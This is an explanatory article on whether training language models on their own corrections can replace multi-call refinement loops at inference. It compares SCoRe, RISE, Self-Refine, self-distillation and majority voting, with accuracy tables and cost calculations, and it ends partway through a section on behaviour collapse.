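# Can training on self-corrections replace extra refinement steps at inference?

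## Single-pass answers, refined answers and how to compare them

Large language models usually give the user the first response they write. The same model can often do better with refinement, in which the model itself or an outside check, such as a set of software tests, finds faults in a draft, and the user sees only the model's revised version. Refinement takes extra computing on every query. Developers can also do the revising during training, teaching the model to give the corrected answer at once. This training happens only once, so if the single answer is good enough, the computing saved on each query makes up for the training after some number of queries, called the break-even volume. How good the single answer looks depends partly on the training and partly on what one compares it with.

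In one grade-school problem, Jennifer spends 20 minutes a day grooming each of her two dachshunds, and the task is to find how many hours this takes her in 30 days. A small model writes a program that multiplies 20 by 2 and then by 30, and returns 1,200. That is correct in minutes, but the answer should be in hours. This first attempt is a single pass. In a refinement loop, a second call to a model receives the question and the faulty program, adds a line that divides by 60, and returns 20. Each attempt is a turn, so the draft is the first turn and the correction is the second. Developers could collect thousands of such drafts and corrections and train the original model on them. If the training works, the model will divide by 60 on its first attempt at a similar new question, such as one about minutes of piano practice, and the answer won't need correcting.

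Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, printed the dachshund problem with both programs. The wider question goes back to their work, though they proposed adding passes rather than removing them. They objected that standard practice treats the first output as finished, which wastes nearly right answers and makes the model "start from scratch". They left the generating model unchanged and trained a second model, the corrector, on pairs of worse and better outputs for the same prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, one round of correction raised the share of right answers from 8.57% to 21.26%, with 1.3 billion parameters in each model. For comparison, they cited a 2.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on extra programs it had written itself. That model scored 19.50% in a single pass, against 18.80%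 without the extra programs.

A separate corrector made sense partly because outsiders couldn't retrain many large models, which were too big or whose weights weren't released. Anyone with the weights may be able to train the generator to do the corrector's job, which would make the extra call unnecessary. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model tries a task, reflects on the feedback and tries again. It is then trained to reproduce the successful second attempts from the original question alone. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes its version of this approach as "training with reflection, inference without".

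### What the training changes

A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

On the dachshund question, the small model might put 80% of its probability on programs that stop at minutes and 10% on programs that convert to hours, and training changes these probabilities.

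A refinement loop defines a distribution over final answers too. Welleck and colleagues wrote it as a sum over every possible draft y₀:

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) · p_θ(y | y₀, x)

Here p₀ is the generator and p_θ is the corrector. Summing over the drafts leaves a distribution over answers that depends only on the question. A single model could therefore, in principle, give the same answers with the same probabilities in one call. Only experiments can show whether training can get a real model to do this on questions it has not practised.

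The source of the criticism matters here. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only the question and its own draft. External feedback adds outside information, such as a test result, a search result, a judge's critique or a user's complaint. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, draws much the same distinction. A failed test can contain a fact that the model could not get by thinking longer about the question, and a model trained to answer without feedback won't have that fact.

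Fine-tuning is one of three main ways developers can shift the probabilities. It continues training an existing model on chosen examples, which makes each token of the example response more probable. An example could be the dachshund question followed directly by the corrected program.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a checker, not example answers, which makes it convenient for maths and code. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes it, the model samples a group of responses to one prompt, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With eight responses, two of them right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets a weight of about +1.7 and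 each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Training is on-policy when it uses responses from the current version of the model rather than a fixed, older dataset. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which the student and teacher are the same model with different inputs. The student gets only the problem, while the teacher also gets extra context such as a reference solution. That context can also be a corrected draft. Training usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical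 and grows as they become more different.

### What counts as one pass

Researchers use "one pass" to mean at least three different things: an answer with no written reasoning, a single response that includes reasoning, or one call to the model instead of several, whatever the response contains. The second meaning makes single-pass answers harder to distinguish from refined ones, because the reasoning may contain reflection, which is text in which the model re-examines something it has already answered. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every model evaluated showed some ability to recover within the same response, including models whose developers had not advertised any training for it.

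From here on, "single pass" means one call that returns one response, with or without written reasoning, unless noted otherwise. This is the meaning that matters to someone deciding whether to build a refinement loop, but fewer calls do not always mean less computing. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow up to 38,912 tokens for what they call a first attempt, which leaves plenty of room to draft, check and redo an answer. A model could go from three calls to one and still write just as much by moving its revisions into the reasoning.

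### Scores for the comparison

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 50 of 100 test questions right in a single pass and 60 with a refinement loop. After its developers train it on corrections, it gets 60 right in a single pass, and they conclude that the training has replaced the loop.

Two further measurements would make that conclusion a good deal weaker. One is the score of a control model: the same base model, trained on the same problems but without the corrections. Say it gets 54 in a single pass. The other is the score of the newly trained model when it, too, has a refinement loop. Say that is 64. Write S for the trained model's single-pass score (60), R for its score with refinement (64) and C for the control model's single-pass score (54). Then:

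Share carried over = (S − C) / (R − C) = (60 − 54) / (64 − 54) = 60%

Remaining gain = R − S = 64 − 60 = 4 points

The trained model gained 10 points, 6 from the corrections and 4 from ordinary practice on the problems. Replacing C with the untrained model's score of 50 raises the share to 10/14, or 71%, because it also credits the corrections with the 4 points from practice.

The share has the same form as an established measure, the "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) applies to strong models that learn from weaker supervisors. It also has the same weaknesses. The ratio is meaningless if R is no higher than C, and if R is only slightly higher, one point of noise in any score can change it greatly. A more serious problem is that the share can be high even when training damages the model's ability to revise. If the trained model scores 56 both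 in a single pass and with the loop, the share is (56 − 54) / (56 − 54), or 100%, even though the old model did better with refinement. Something close to this happened in an ablation in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that rewarded the model only for its first answer. That answer improved, but a second turn then made things worse on average. The share is therefore of little use without the raw scores.

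### Why the control matters

Liu and colleagues started several training runs from one version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which solved 60.0% of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Training with GRPO, without reflections, raised its score to 68.0%. Their own method, in which a copy of the model that has read a reflection on an earlier attempt scores the student's tokens, raised it to 73.3%. With three rounds of refinement, that model reached 78.5%. With the GRPO run as the control, the share carried over is 5.3/10.5, about 50%. Measured from the starting model, it would be 72%. Another possible control is the paper's version of the method without reflections, which scored 65.8% and gives a share of 59%. The test has only 30 problems, so the method's 5.3-point lead over GRPO amounts to fewer than two problems.

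Training can raise scores even when it contains no information about right answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models at random. One checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 began at 13.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems and gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, with the best run finishing at 57%. A slightly earlier checkpoint, trained on the same responses and rewards, gained 2.9 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a similar split between model families. Random rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard maths test, but did little for Llama-3.1-8B or harmed it. Much of Qwen's apparent gain came from the model getting used to the prompt format. A control built on a different base model would therefore not be valid.

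The best controls change only the content of the hint given to the teacher. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) describes a self-distillation experiment in which the teacher's prompt includes the right formula for the problem. In one control, the teacher gets the same prompt as the student, and in another, its prompt includes the formula for a different mechanism. Any advantage of training with the right formula over both controls has to come from the formula itself. An experiment on corrections could use similar controls, giving the teacher either no correction or the correction to a different question.

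### Two meanings of "replace"

The developers in the invented example were right in one sense, because a single pass of their trained model matched the old model with its loop. But people also say that training replaces refinement when they mean that a loop would add nothing to the trained model, and in the example it added 4 points. The two claims are easy to confuse because both can start from the same true observation. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, that training can absorb the gains of refinement until answers that once needed a long search come out in a single pass. They write in the same passage that more computing at inference keeps adding to whatever model the training has produced.

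Wu and colleagues measured both single-pass and refined answers. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 by self-distillation, giving the teacher the model's own earlier solutions and revisions as extra context, and averaged the results over five maths competitions. "Refined" below means after ten rounds of revision. For C, the table uses OPSD-TTT, one of the rival methods they ran. It is the nearest thing to a control because it also uses self-distillation on the same questions, but its teacher gets only a final answer from the model, without a solution or revision.

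| Accuracy (%) | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, single pass | 34.84 | 55.76 | 60.10 |
| Old model, refined | 39.73 | 64.33 | 66.31 |
| Near-control, single pass (C) | 39.85 | 59.36 | 61.55 |
| Trained model, single pass (S) | 41.99 | 61.90 | 64.17 |
| Trained model, refined (R) | 50.48 | 69.64 | 72.24 |
| Share carried over | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Remaining gain (points) | 8.49 | 7.74 | 8.07 |

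After training, the smallest model scores higher in a single pass than it did with refinement before training. The two larger models fall a little over two points short of their earlier refined scores. A refinement loop still adds about eight points at every size after training, so these results don't support the idea that refinement has become unnecessary.

Beating the old refinement loop is also weak evidence that training on corrections helps, because ordinary training can do it without showing the model any corrections. At 1.7 billion parameters, the near-control also beats the loop, though only narrowly (39.85 against 39.73). Liu and colleagues put the benefit of refinement for their starting model at 0.9 points a round, which would take it to roughly 63% after three rounds, while plain GRPO reached 68%.

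The results in the table are biased in the method's favor in one respect, because Wu and colleagues trained each model on the same competition questions used to test it, though without the answers. When they trained the 4B model on one competition and tested it on others, its lead over the near-control shrank from 2.5 points to about half a point.

They also analyse an idealised version of this training, in which every update copies the teacher's distribution exactly. In theory, after n updates of the basic method, the model's first attempt is equivalent to the old model's attempt number n + 1. Further refinement stops helping only as the number of updates approaches infinity, when the model reaches the accuracy the old model would have reached by revising forever. Real updates are not exact, and the eight-point difference remained after 100 of them.

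Matching the existing refinement loop in one call is enough for someone who runs a model at scale and is content with the loop's quality, even if further refinement would still improve the answers. For someone who needs the best answer the model can give, that remaining gain is the first thing to check.

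## What a refinement loop adds at inference and what it costs

Replacing a refinement loop makes sense only if the loop improves answers, and for many models and tasks it doesn't. Revision can fix a wrong draft or introduce errors into a correct one, and each round generates more text and takes more time.

### The loop, call by call

The loop begins with a call that writes a draft. The next call reads the question and the draft and writes feedback, such as "the answer is in minutes, not hours". Another call reads all of that and writes a revised answer. Feedback and revision then alternate until a stopping rule ends the loop. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Act II*, a survey of ways to use more computing at inference, give a general version in which every call reads the question and everything written since. Suppose the question takes 100 tokens, each answer 300 and each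 piece of feedback 200. Two rounds then look like this:

| Call | What it reads | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Question | 100 | 300 |
| Feedback 1 | Question, draft | 400 | 200 |
| Revision 1 | Question, draft, feedback 1 | 600 | 300 |
| Feedback 2 | All of the above, revision 1 | 900 | 200 |
| Revision 2 | All of the above, feedback 2 | 1,100 | 300 |
| Total | | 3,100 | 1,300 |

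A single pass would read 100 tokens and write 300. Some loops read fewer tokens by dropping older text. The revision prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, contains only the question, the previous attempt and its critique. With such a prompt, the second round would read 1,000 tokens instead of 2,000.

In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), one model drafts, criticises and revises its answer under different prompts, with no extra training. Other loops get feedback from a separate program, such as a code interpreter, or skip the feedback and just prompt the model for a better answer.

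The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. Another is to stop when the model judges its answer right, which can silently disable the loop. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion, a 2023 method that retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, judged all 300 of its answers right, although about a quarter were wrong on one test and more than half on the other. The loop never ran, so the score reported for Reflexion was that of a single pass.

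### Fixing and breaking answers

Let a be the share of questions the model gets right on its first attempt. Revision fixes a share f of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones. After one round, the right answers are the right drafts that survived, a(1 − b), plus the wrong drafts that revision fixed, (1 − a)f:

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f = a + (1 − a)f − ab

If a = 0.60, f = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the model first gets 60 out of 100 questions right. Revision then fixes 10 of the 40 wrong answers and breaks 3 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy rises to 67%. The loop lowers accuracy when it breaks more answers than it fixes, which happens when b is above (1 − a)f / a. In this example, that threshold is 0.10/0.60, or about 17% of the answers that were right at first.

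The same f and b can lower accuracy if the model starts out better. At a starting accuracy of 90%, revision fixes 2.5 answers in 100 and breaks 4.5, so accuracy falls to 88%. To break even, revision would have to break fewer than 3% of the right answers.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured how often open models fixed wrong answers and broke right ones when they revised once without outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points, because it had started at 17.4% and had few right answers to lose. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. It had started at 89.3%, and at that accuracy and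 fix rate, breaking more than 4.2% of the right answers lowers the score.

That 17.4% is suspiciously low, since Mirzaei's much smaller Qwen model got about 70% on the same benchmark with one sample. Some of the Llama drafts may have failed because the scoring program could not find an answer in them, or because the set-up left too little room for reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these effects for small and mid-sized models by looking at the cases where both answers are readable. Accuracy changed little in those cases, and nearly all the variation in the measured gains came from formatting. A developer could get gains from formatting by fixing the prompt, without a loop or training.

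If f and b stay the same in every round, the formula implies that accuracy approaches f / (f + b), whatever the starting accuracy. In the example the limit is 83.3%, and the first three rounds reach 67.0%, 71.9% and 75.3%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit for a single question, assuming that the model is given only the latest answer in each round. On a whole test set, f should fall with each round, because the early rounds fix the easy mistakes and leave the hard ones. Real loops will therefore tend to level off sooner than the formula predicts with fixed rates.

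### Where the feedback comes from

If an outside check identifies the correct drafts, the loop can leave them unchanged, and b drops to zero. In the example, accuracy then reaches 70% after one round instead of 67%, and approaches 100% with further rounds instead of 83%.

This largely explains why early results disagreed. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Output Critique* that Self-Refine improved results by 20% on average across its tasks, but only modestly on mathematical reasoning. Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* in the same year as Self-Refine. According to Mirzaei's summary, they found that models often did worse after revising a draft when they had no information about whether it was right. Many of the gains that others had reported came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. Those gains would disappear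 in deployment, where the correct answer isn't available.

Feedback from tools can sometimes replace the correct answer as a guide for revision. Xia and colleagues conclude from the literature that with reliable feedback, such as that from a code interpreter or proof checker, accuracy rises over several rounds before levelling off. If a model is poor at critiquing and has only its own feedback, extra rounds can lower accuracy. Training can improve the model's revisions, which was the aim of SCoRe, a 2024 reinforcement learning method.

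Recognizing that a draft is wrong is different from identifying the error. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing item from the test. Three of the models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the questions. Each model then had to explain why its rejected questions had failed and try again, while its accepted questions stayed the same.

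One round of this raised the share of valid questions from 23.0% to 44.1%, so f was about 27%, with b fixed at zero. But 85% of the retries that failed had the same kind of fault as the original, most notably copying. Telling the model only to replace the rejected questions worked about as well as giving it its own step-by-step instructions or keywords, though giving it its own written explanations worked somewhat better. The benefit seems to have come mostly from the judges' verdicts and a second try, and little from the model's diagnosis.

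### Results on different kinds of task

Without outside feedback, the effect of revision depends heavily on the task. Across the 29 models in Zhang's data, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang tried five prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, keeping the drafts fixed. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed the model harder to change its answer broke more answers than they fixed.

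In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) asked six models, from SmolLM2-1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. The questions came from two tests, one about ambiguous pronouns and one about common misconceptions, and the models had up to five rounds to revise their answers. With open-ended answers, accuracy rose in the first round or two and then levelled off or fell. Both f and b were fairly high at first, and in later rounds the models changed more and more right answers to wrong ones. With multiple choice, the models seldom changed their answers. They kept the right ones but also most of the wrong ones, so accuracy rose slowly or not at all. Neither bigger models nor prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced steady improvement over all five rounds.

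The type of feedback can matter even when the model writes all of it. Wan and colleagues propose Self-Thought, in which the model writes a template of the problem instead of criticising its draft. The template lists the problem's variables, constraints and type, and the model then solves the problem again using both the template and the draft. The table gives average accuracy after one round on five tasks: the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, word sorting, chess problems and two years of the AIME mathematics competition.

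| Accuracy (%) | First attempt | After Self-Refine | After Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 32 | 44 |

In Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four given numbers, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 38.8% of its first attempts. Self-Refine then fixed 18% of its wrong answers and broke 63% of its right ones, while Self-Thought fixed 83% and broke 5%. The two strongest models in the table, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, gained only 5 and 3 points from Self-Thought. This fits the formula, since they had fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break.

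Wan and colleagues tested whether the model could skip the loop by using the template instructions from the start. On the AIME problems, they gave it the instructions and asked for the final answer directly. It did clearly worse than with the full procedure, so writing the template in a separate step seems to help. They also gave the two smaller models templates written by GPT-4o-mini, which raised Qwen to 28% and Llama to 62%. This isn't intrinsic self-correction, because the templates came from another model, and the researchers picked them from cases in which GPT-4o-mini had corrected its answer successfully.

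### Comparing the loop with independent samples

All these gains are measured against a single pass, but extra calls can help even without any criticism. The simplest method, called self-consistency, is to ask the model the same question several times independently and return the most common final answer. If 40% of the samples give the right answer and the rest are scattered over many different numbers, the right answer wins the vote. A loop of k calls should therefore have to beat a vote over k independent samples. Programs and essays seldom match exactly, so they need another method of selection.

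Voting can't correct a mistake that appears in most of the model's samples. If the model leaves its answer to the dachshund problem in minutes 80% of the time, the majority answer will be in minutes too. Good feedback could fix that mistake, so in principle a loop can solve problems that voting can't.

Mirzaei tested whether this happens in practice with seven methods, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks. The study compared every method with voting at the same number of generated tokens, including those used for criticism. Self-Refine ran for three rounds, which takes seven calls.

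| Accuracy (%) | Single pass | Self-Refine | Voting at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine generated about five to six times as much text as a single pass but never scored higher. Voting scored 3.6 to 6.3 points higher than Self-Refine in all six settings, although only three of those differences were statistically significant. Across all 36 comparisons in the experiment, no method did significantly better than voting, and in ten comparisons the other method did significantly worse.

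Letting the model choose among its own samples was no more accurate than taking the most common answer. With the same eight samples on GSM8K, the 1.5B model's choice was right 71.3% of the time, while the most common answer was right 79.3%. At 7B, the gap shrank to two points or less, too small to distinguish from chance.

If a trained model matches its old refinement loop in a single pass, it may not have improved, because the loop may have been no better than a single pass before training. For maths at these sizes, voting is harder to match than the loop.

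Mirzaei's result has limits, however. The models are small, maths suits voting unusually well, and a cap of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some of the longer solutions. The cap hurts methods with a single final answer more than it hurts voting, which can still work when a few samples are unfinished. On the MATH-500 questions that every method answered, Self-Refine's deficit at 7B shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant.

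*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found almost the opposite with larger models. It compared 3, 6 or 9 successive attempts, each building on the ones before, with the same number of independent attempts. The successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 configurations. The gap was largest for Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME, where it scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

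Their token limit may explain much of this. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which is tight for a competition problem. A successive attempt can continue unfinished reasoning, while an independent attempt has to start over and may run out of tokens at the same place. The experiment therefore partly compares long reasoning with short reasoning. Sharma and Chopra also combined the successive answers by a weighted vote, so their winning method was not a plain loop that returns its last revision.

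A loop can also get stuck circling among a set of answers that it is unlikely to leave. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested three refinement methods with three models on three sets of maths and game problems. On average, 53.8% of the runs got stuck this way within the first four steps. Sometimes the set contained only wrong answers, even though another run with the same model found the right one. For those questions f has fallen almost to zero, so more rounds are wasted.

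Rance and colleagues got some stalled runs to make progress again by switching between two different models. The mixed loops had a solve rate 3.3 percentage points higher than independent sampling with the same number of attempts. A problem counted as solved if the right answer appeared at any point, so a real system would still need a way to recognise that answer.

Loops look better where feedback carries more information. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), rounds of verification and refinement scored about 0.49 on competitive programming and parallel attempts scored about 0.45, with 160,000 tokens each. Combining the two methods worked best. Loops can also save tokens by stopping early. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On the 2024 AIME, one model scored 90.0% this way and 90.6% with a vote over 20 samples, but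 refinement used about a fifth of the tokens.

### Tokens and waiting time

Methods that generate the same number of tokens can require different amounts of compute because they process different amounts of input. With the token lengths from the first example, three rounds of refinement generate 1,800 tokens, the same as six independent samples. Sampling processes the question six times, for 600 input tokens. The loop processes 6,100 input tokens if each call includes the full history, or 3,100 if each includes only the latest answer and feedback.

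Mirzaei didn't record how many input tokens Self-Refine used, but did reconstruct the figure for the method in which a model chooses among eight samples. That method used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, because the input to the final call included all eight solutions. Voting used only 0.22 to 0.37. Counting input tokens widened the smaller models' deficit against voting, in one case from 14.1 points to 16.8. The cost of the extra input depends on the provider's prices and on whether the server can reuse its earlier processing of the same text. Mirzaei expects output tokens to make up most of the bill.

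Extra hardware can shorten the wait for independent samples, but not for a loop, because each call needs the previous one's output. At 50 tokens a second, ignoring the time to process the input, the three rounds take 36 seconds. Six samples run in parallel take about six seconds, or slightly more if one of them is long. A single pass also takes about six seconds, without extra hardware, and can show the user its first words immediately, while a loop has to hold back the draft until it has finished revising.

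## Training a model to revise, and what happens to its first answer

Most of the loops described so far used models that were not trained to revise. Developers can train a model to revise by rewarding it when its second attempt is right. They usually do this to improve the loop rather than replace it. But the same weights produce both attempts, so the training may also improve the first answer.

Researchers often compare methods of this kind with SCoRe, which a Google DeepMind team introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The team worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, and held back 500 of them for testing. The model answers a question and is then told that its solution might contain an error, which it should correct. The instruction is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong, so this is intrinsic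 self-correction. A checker compares the attempts with the known answer only during training.

Write r(y) = 1 if an attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training maximises the average, over the training questions, of

r(y₁) + r(y₂)

The model writes y₁ from the question alone, and y₂ from the question, y₁, and the instruction. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the first term.

### Imitating corrections

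The team first tried supervised fine-tuning, which needs only examples of good corrections. Before training the model, they had it write many drafts and revisions. For a method called STaR, they kept the cases where the model revised a wrong draft into a right answer, and trained it to reproduce them. For Pair-SFT, a one-model version of the corrector that Welleck and colleagues trained, they paired wrong answers with right ones to the same question. They also tried adding pairs of two right answers, to show the model when to leave an answer alone.

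| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Fixed (points) | Broken (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are calculated over all 500 problems. Within each group of first answers, the untrained model corrected about 10% of the wrong ones and spoiled 30% of the right ones. Where fine-tuning improved the second attempt, it did so mostly by making the model keep its first answer. In the last row, revision never corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. First-attempt accuracy changed little under any of these methods, and the largest gain was 2.8 points.

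One problem was that the examples contained the old model's mistakes. As Pair-SFT went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the old model's drafts and worse at correcting drafts it had just written. The team calls this distribution shift, and on-policy training avoids it.

Fine-tuning can also make a model try to correct itself more often without making those attempts more likely to succeed. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports this result for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on examples of self-correction within one response. However, the researchers were disturbing the model's internal activations during the test, which may have limited how good any retry could be.

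An earlier method, RISE, had more success with fine-tuning because it kept collecting new mistakes. In *Recursive Introspection* (2024), Qu, Zhang and colleagues had the current model attempt a question several times and paired its attempts with better answers, either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 samples by the same model. They then fine-tuned the model on these sequences, giving better answers more weight.

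Their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first learned from a stronger model's examples. Two rounds of RISE then raised the accuracy of its first answer on GSM8K from 32.9% to 37.3%. The accuracy of a majority vote over five successive turns rose much more, from 39.2% to 55.0%. On MATH, the vote's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 10.4%, and the first answer's from 5.5% to 5.8%. Qu and colleagues concluded that RISE does not harm the first answer, and their data support little more than that.

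One result looks more promising. When Llama 3 8B was trained on its own best samples, the accuracy of its first answers on GSM8K rose from 45.3% to 65.6%. The accuracy of the five-turn vote rose only slightly more, from 52.5% to 73.8%. But the experiment has no control model trained on the same samples without the failed attempts, so ordinary training on the questions could explain the whole gain.

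### Behaviour collapse

Reinforcement learning solves the problem of old mistakes, because the model revises drafts it has just written. The DeepMind team tried the simplest version, which rewards only the second attempt. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers, which the team calls "behaviour collapse".

This happens because a model can get its second attempt right in two ways. On the dachshund problem, it can leave the answer in minutes in its draft and divide by 60 in the second attempt, or it can divide by 60 in the draft and copy the result. Both earn the same reward on the training questions, so the reward doesn't favour learning to revise.

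The first attempt improved here even though it earned no reward. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports the same effect in a different task, writing the program that reproduces a given chart. In one phase of training, the researchers optimised only the second attempt, with the first as fixed context, and the first attempt also improved. The second attempt is a complete solution to the same question, so training the model to write it also trains the model to answer the question.

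### How SCoRe keeps the attempts apart

SCoRe has two training stages, both meant to prevent collapse. Stage I rewards only the second attempt and penalises any change in the first:

r(y₂) − β₂ × KL(current first attempts ‖ original first attempts)

Here β₂ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the drafts close to the original model's, so the model can increase its reward only by revising better.

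Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a progress bonus of α × (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) to the second. In the experiments α was 10. A second attempt therefore earns 11 for fixing a wrong draft, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −10 for breaking a right one. (A smaller KL penalty applies to both attempts.)

Fixing a wrong answer brings a much larger reward than keeping a right one, but this bonus affects only the tokens of the second attempt. The tokens of the first attempt are rewarded for that attempt's own correctness, so training doesn't encourage the model to write a bad draft on purpose.

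The table shows the results on MATH, along with some of the versions the team trained to see which parts mattered.

| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| SCoRe without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| SCoRe without fresh first attempts | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on the first attempt only | 61.8 | 59.4 |

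The main result in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Revising lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training with the paper's method, SCoRe, and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Most of the improvement came from revIsion breaking fewer right answers. The share of right first answers that it made wrong fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong first answers that it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

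Training the model to revise raised the accuracy of its first answer by 7.4 points, but training on the first attempt alone raised it by 9.2 (last row). With the second run as the control, S is 60.0, C is 61.8 and R is 64.4, so the share carried over is −1.8/2.6, or about −69%. The 1.8-point difference is only nine problems out of 500, which is too few to conclude that learning to revise harmed the first answer, but there is no sign that it helped. The remaining gain from revision, R − S, is 4.4 points.

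The results are starker for code, where training improved the model's revisions but not its first answers. The team trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. Accuracy on the second attempt rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, while accuracy on the first slipped from 53.7% to 52.4%.

A smaller experiment with Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, gives some support to the opposite view. The team extended SCoRe to three attempts, and on MATH the accuracy went as follows:

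| Gemma 2, accuracy (%) | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| After Stage I | 16.6 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| After Stage II | 23.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

After Stage I, the model needed three attempts to reach 23%. After Stage II, which also rewarded the first attempt, it reached 23% on the first attempt. Successful transfer would produce this result, but so might ordinary training on the first attempt, and the team reports no such run for Gemma. The pattern did not hold on MathOdyssey, a harder set, where accuracy over the whole training rose from 3.6% to 5.7% on the third attempt but fell from 4.1% to 3.9% on the first.

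### Collapse and the single pass

The DeepMind team treats behaviour collapse as a failure because they want a model that revises. Someone who wants to drop the second turn might see it as a success, because a collapsed model gives its best answer first and the second call is redundant. If that is right, collapsed models should have especially good first answers.

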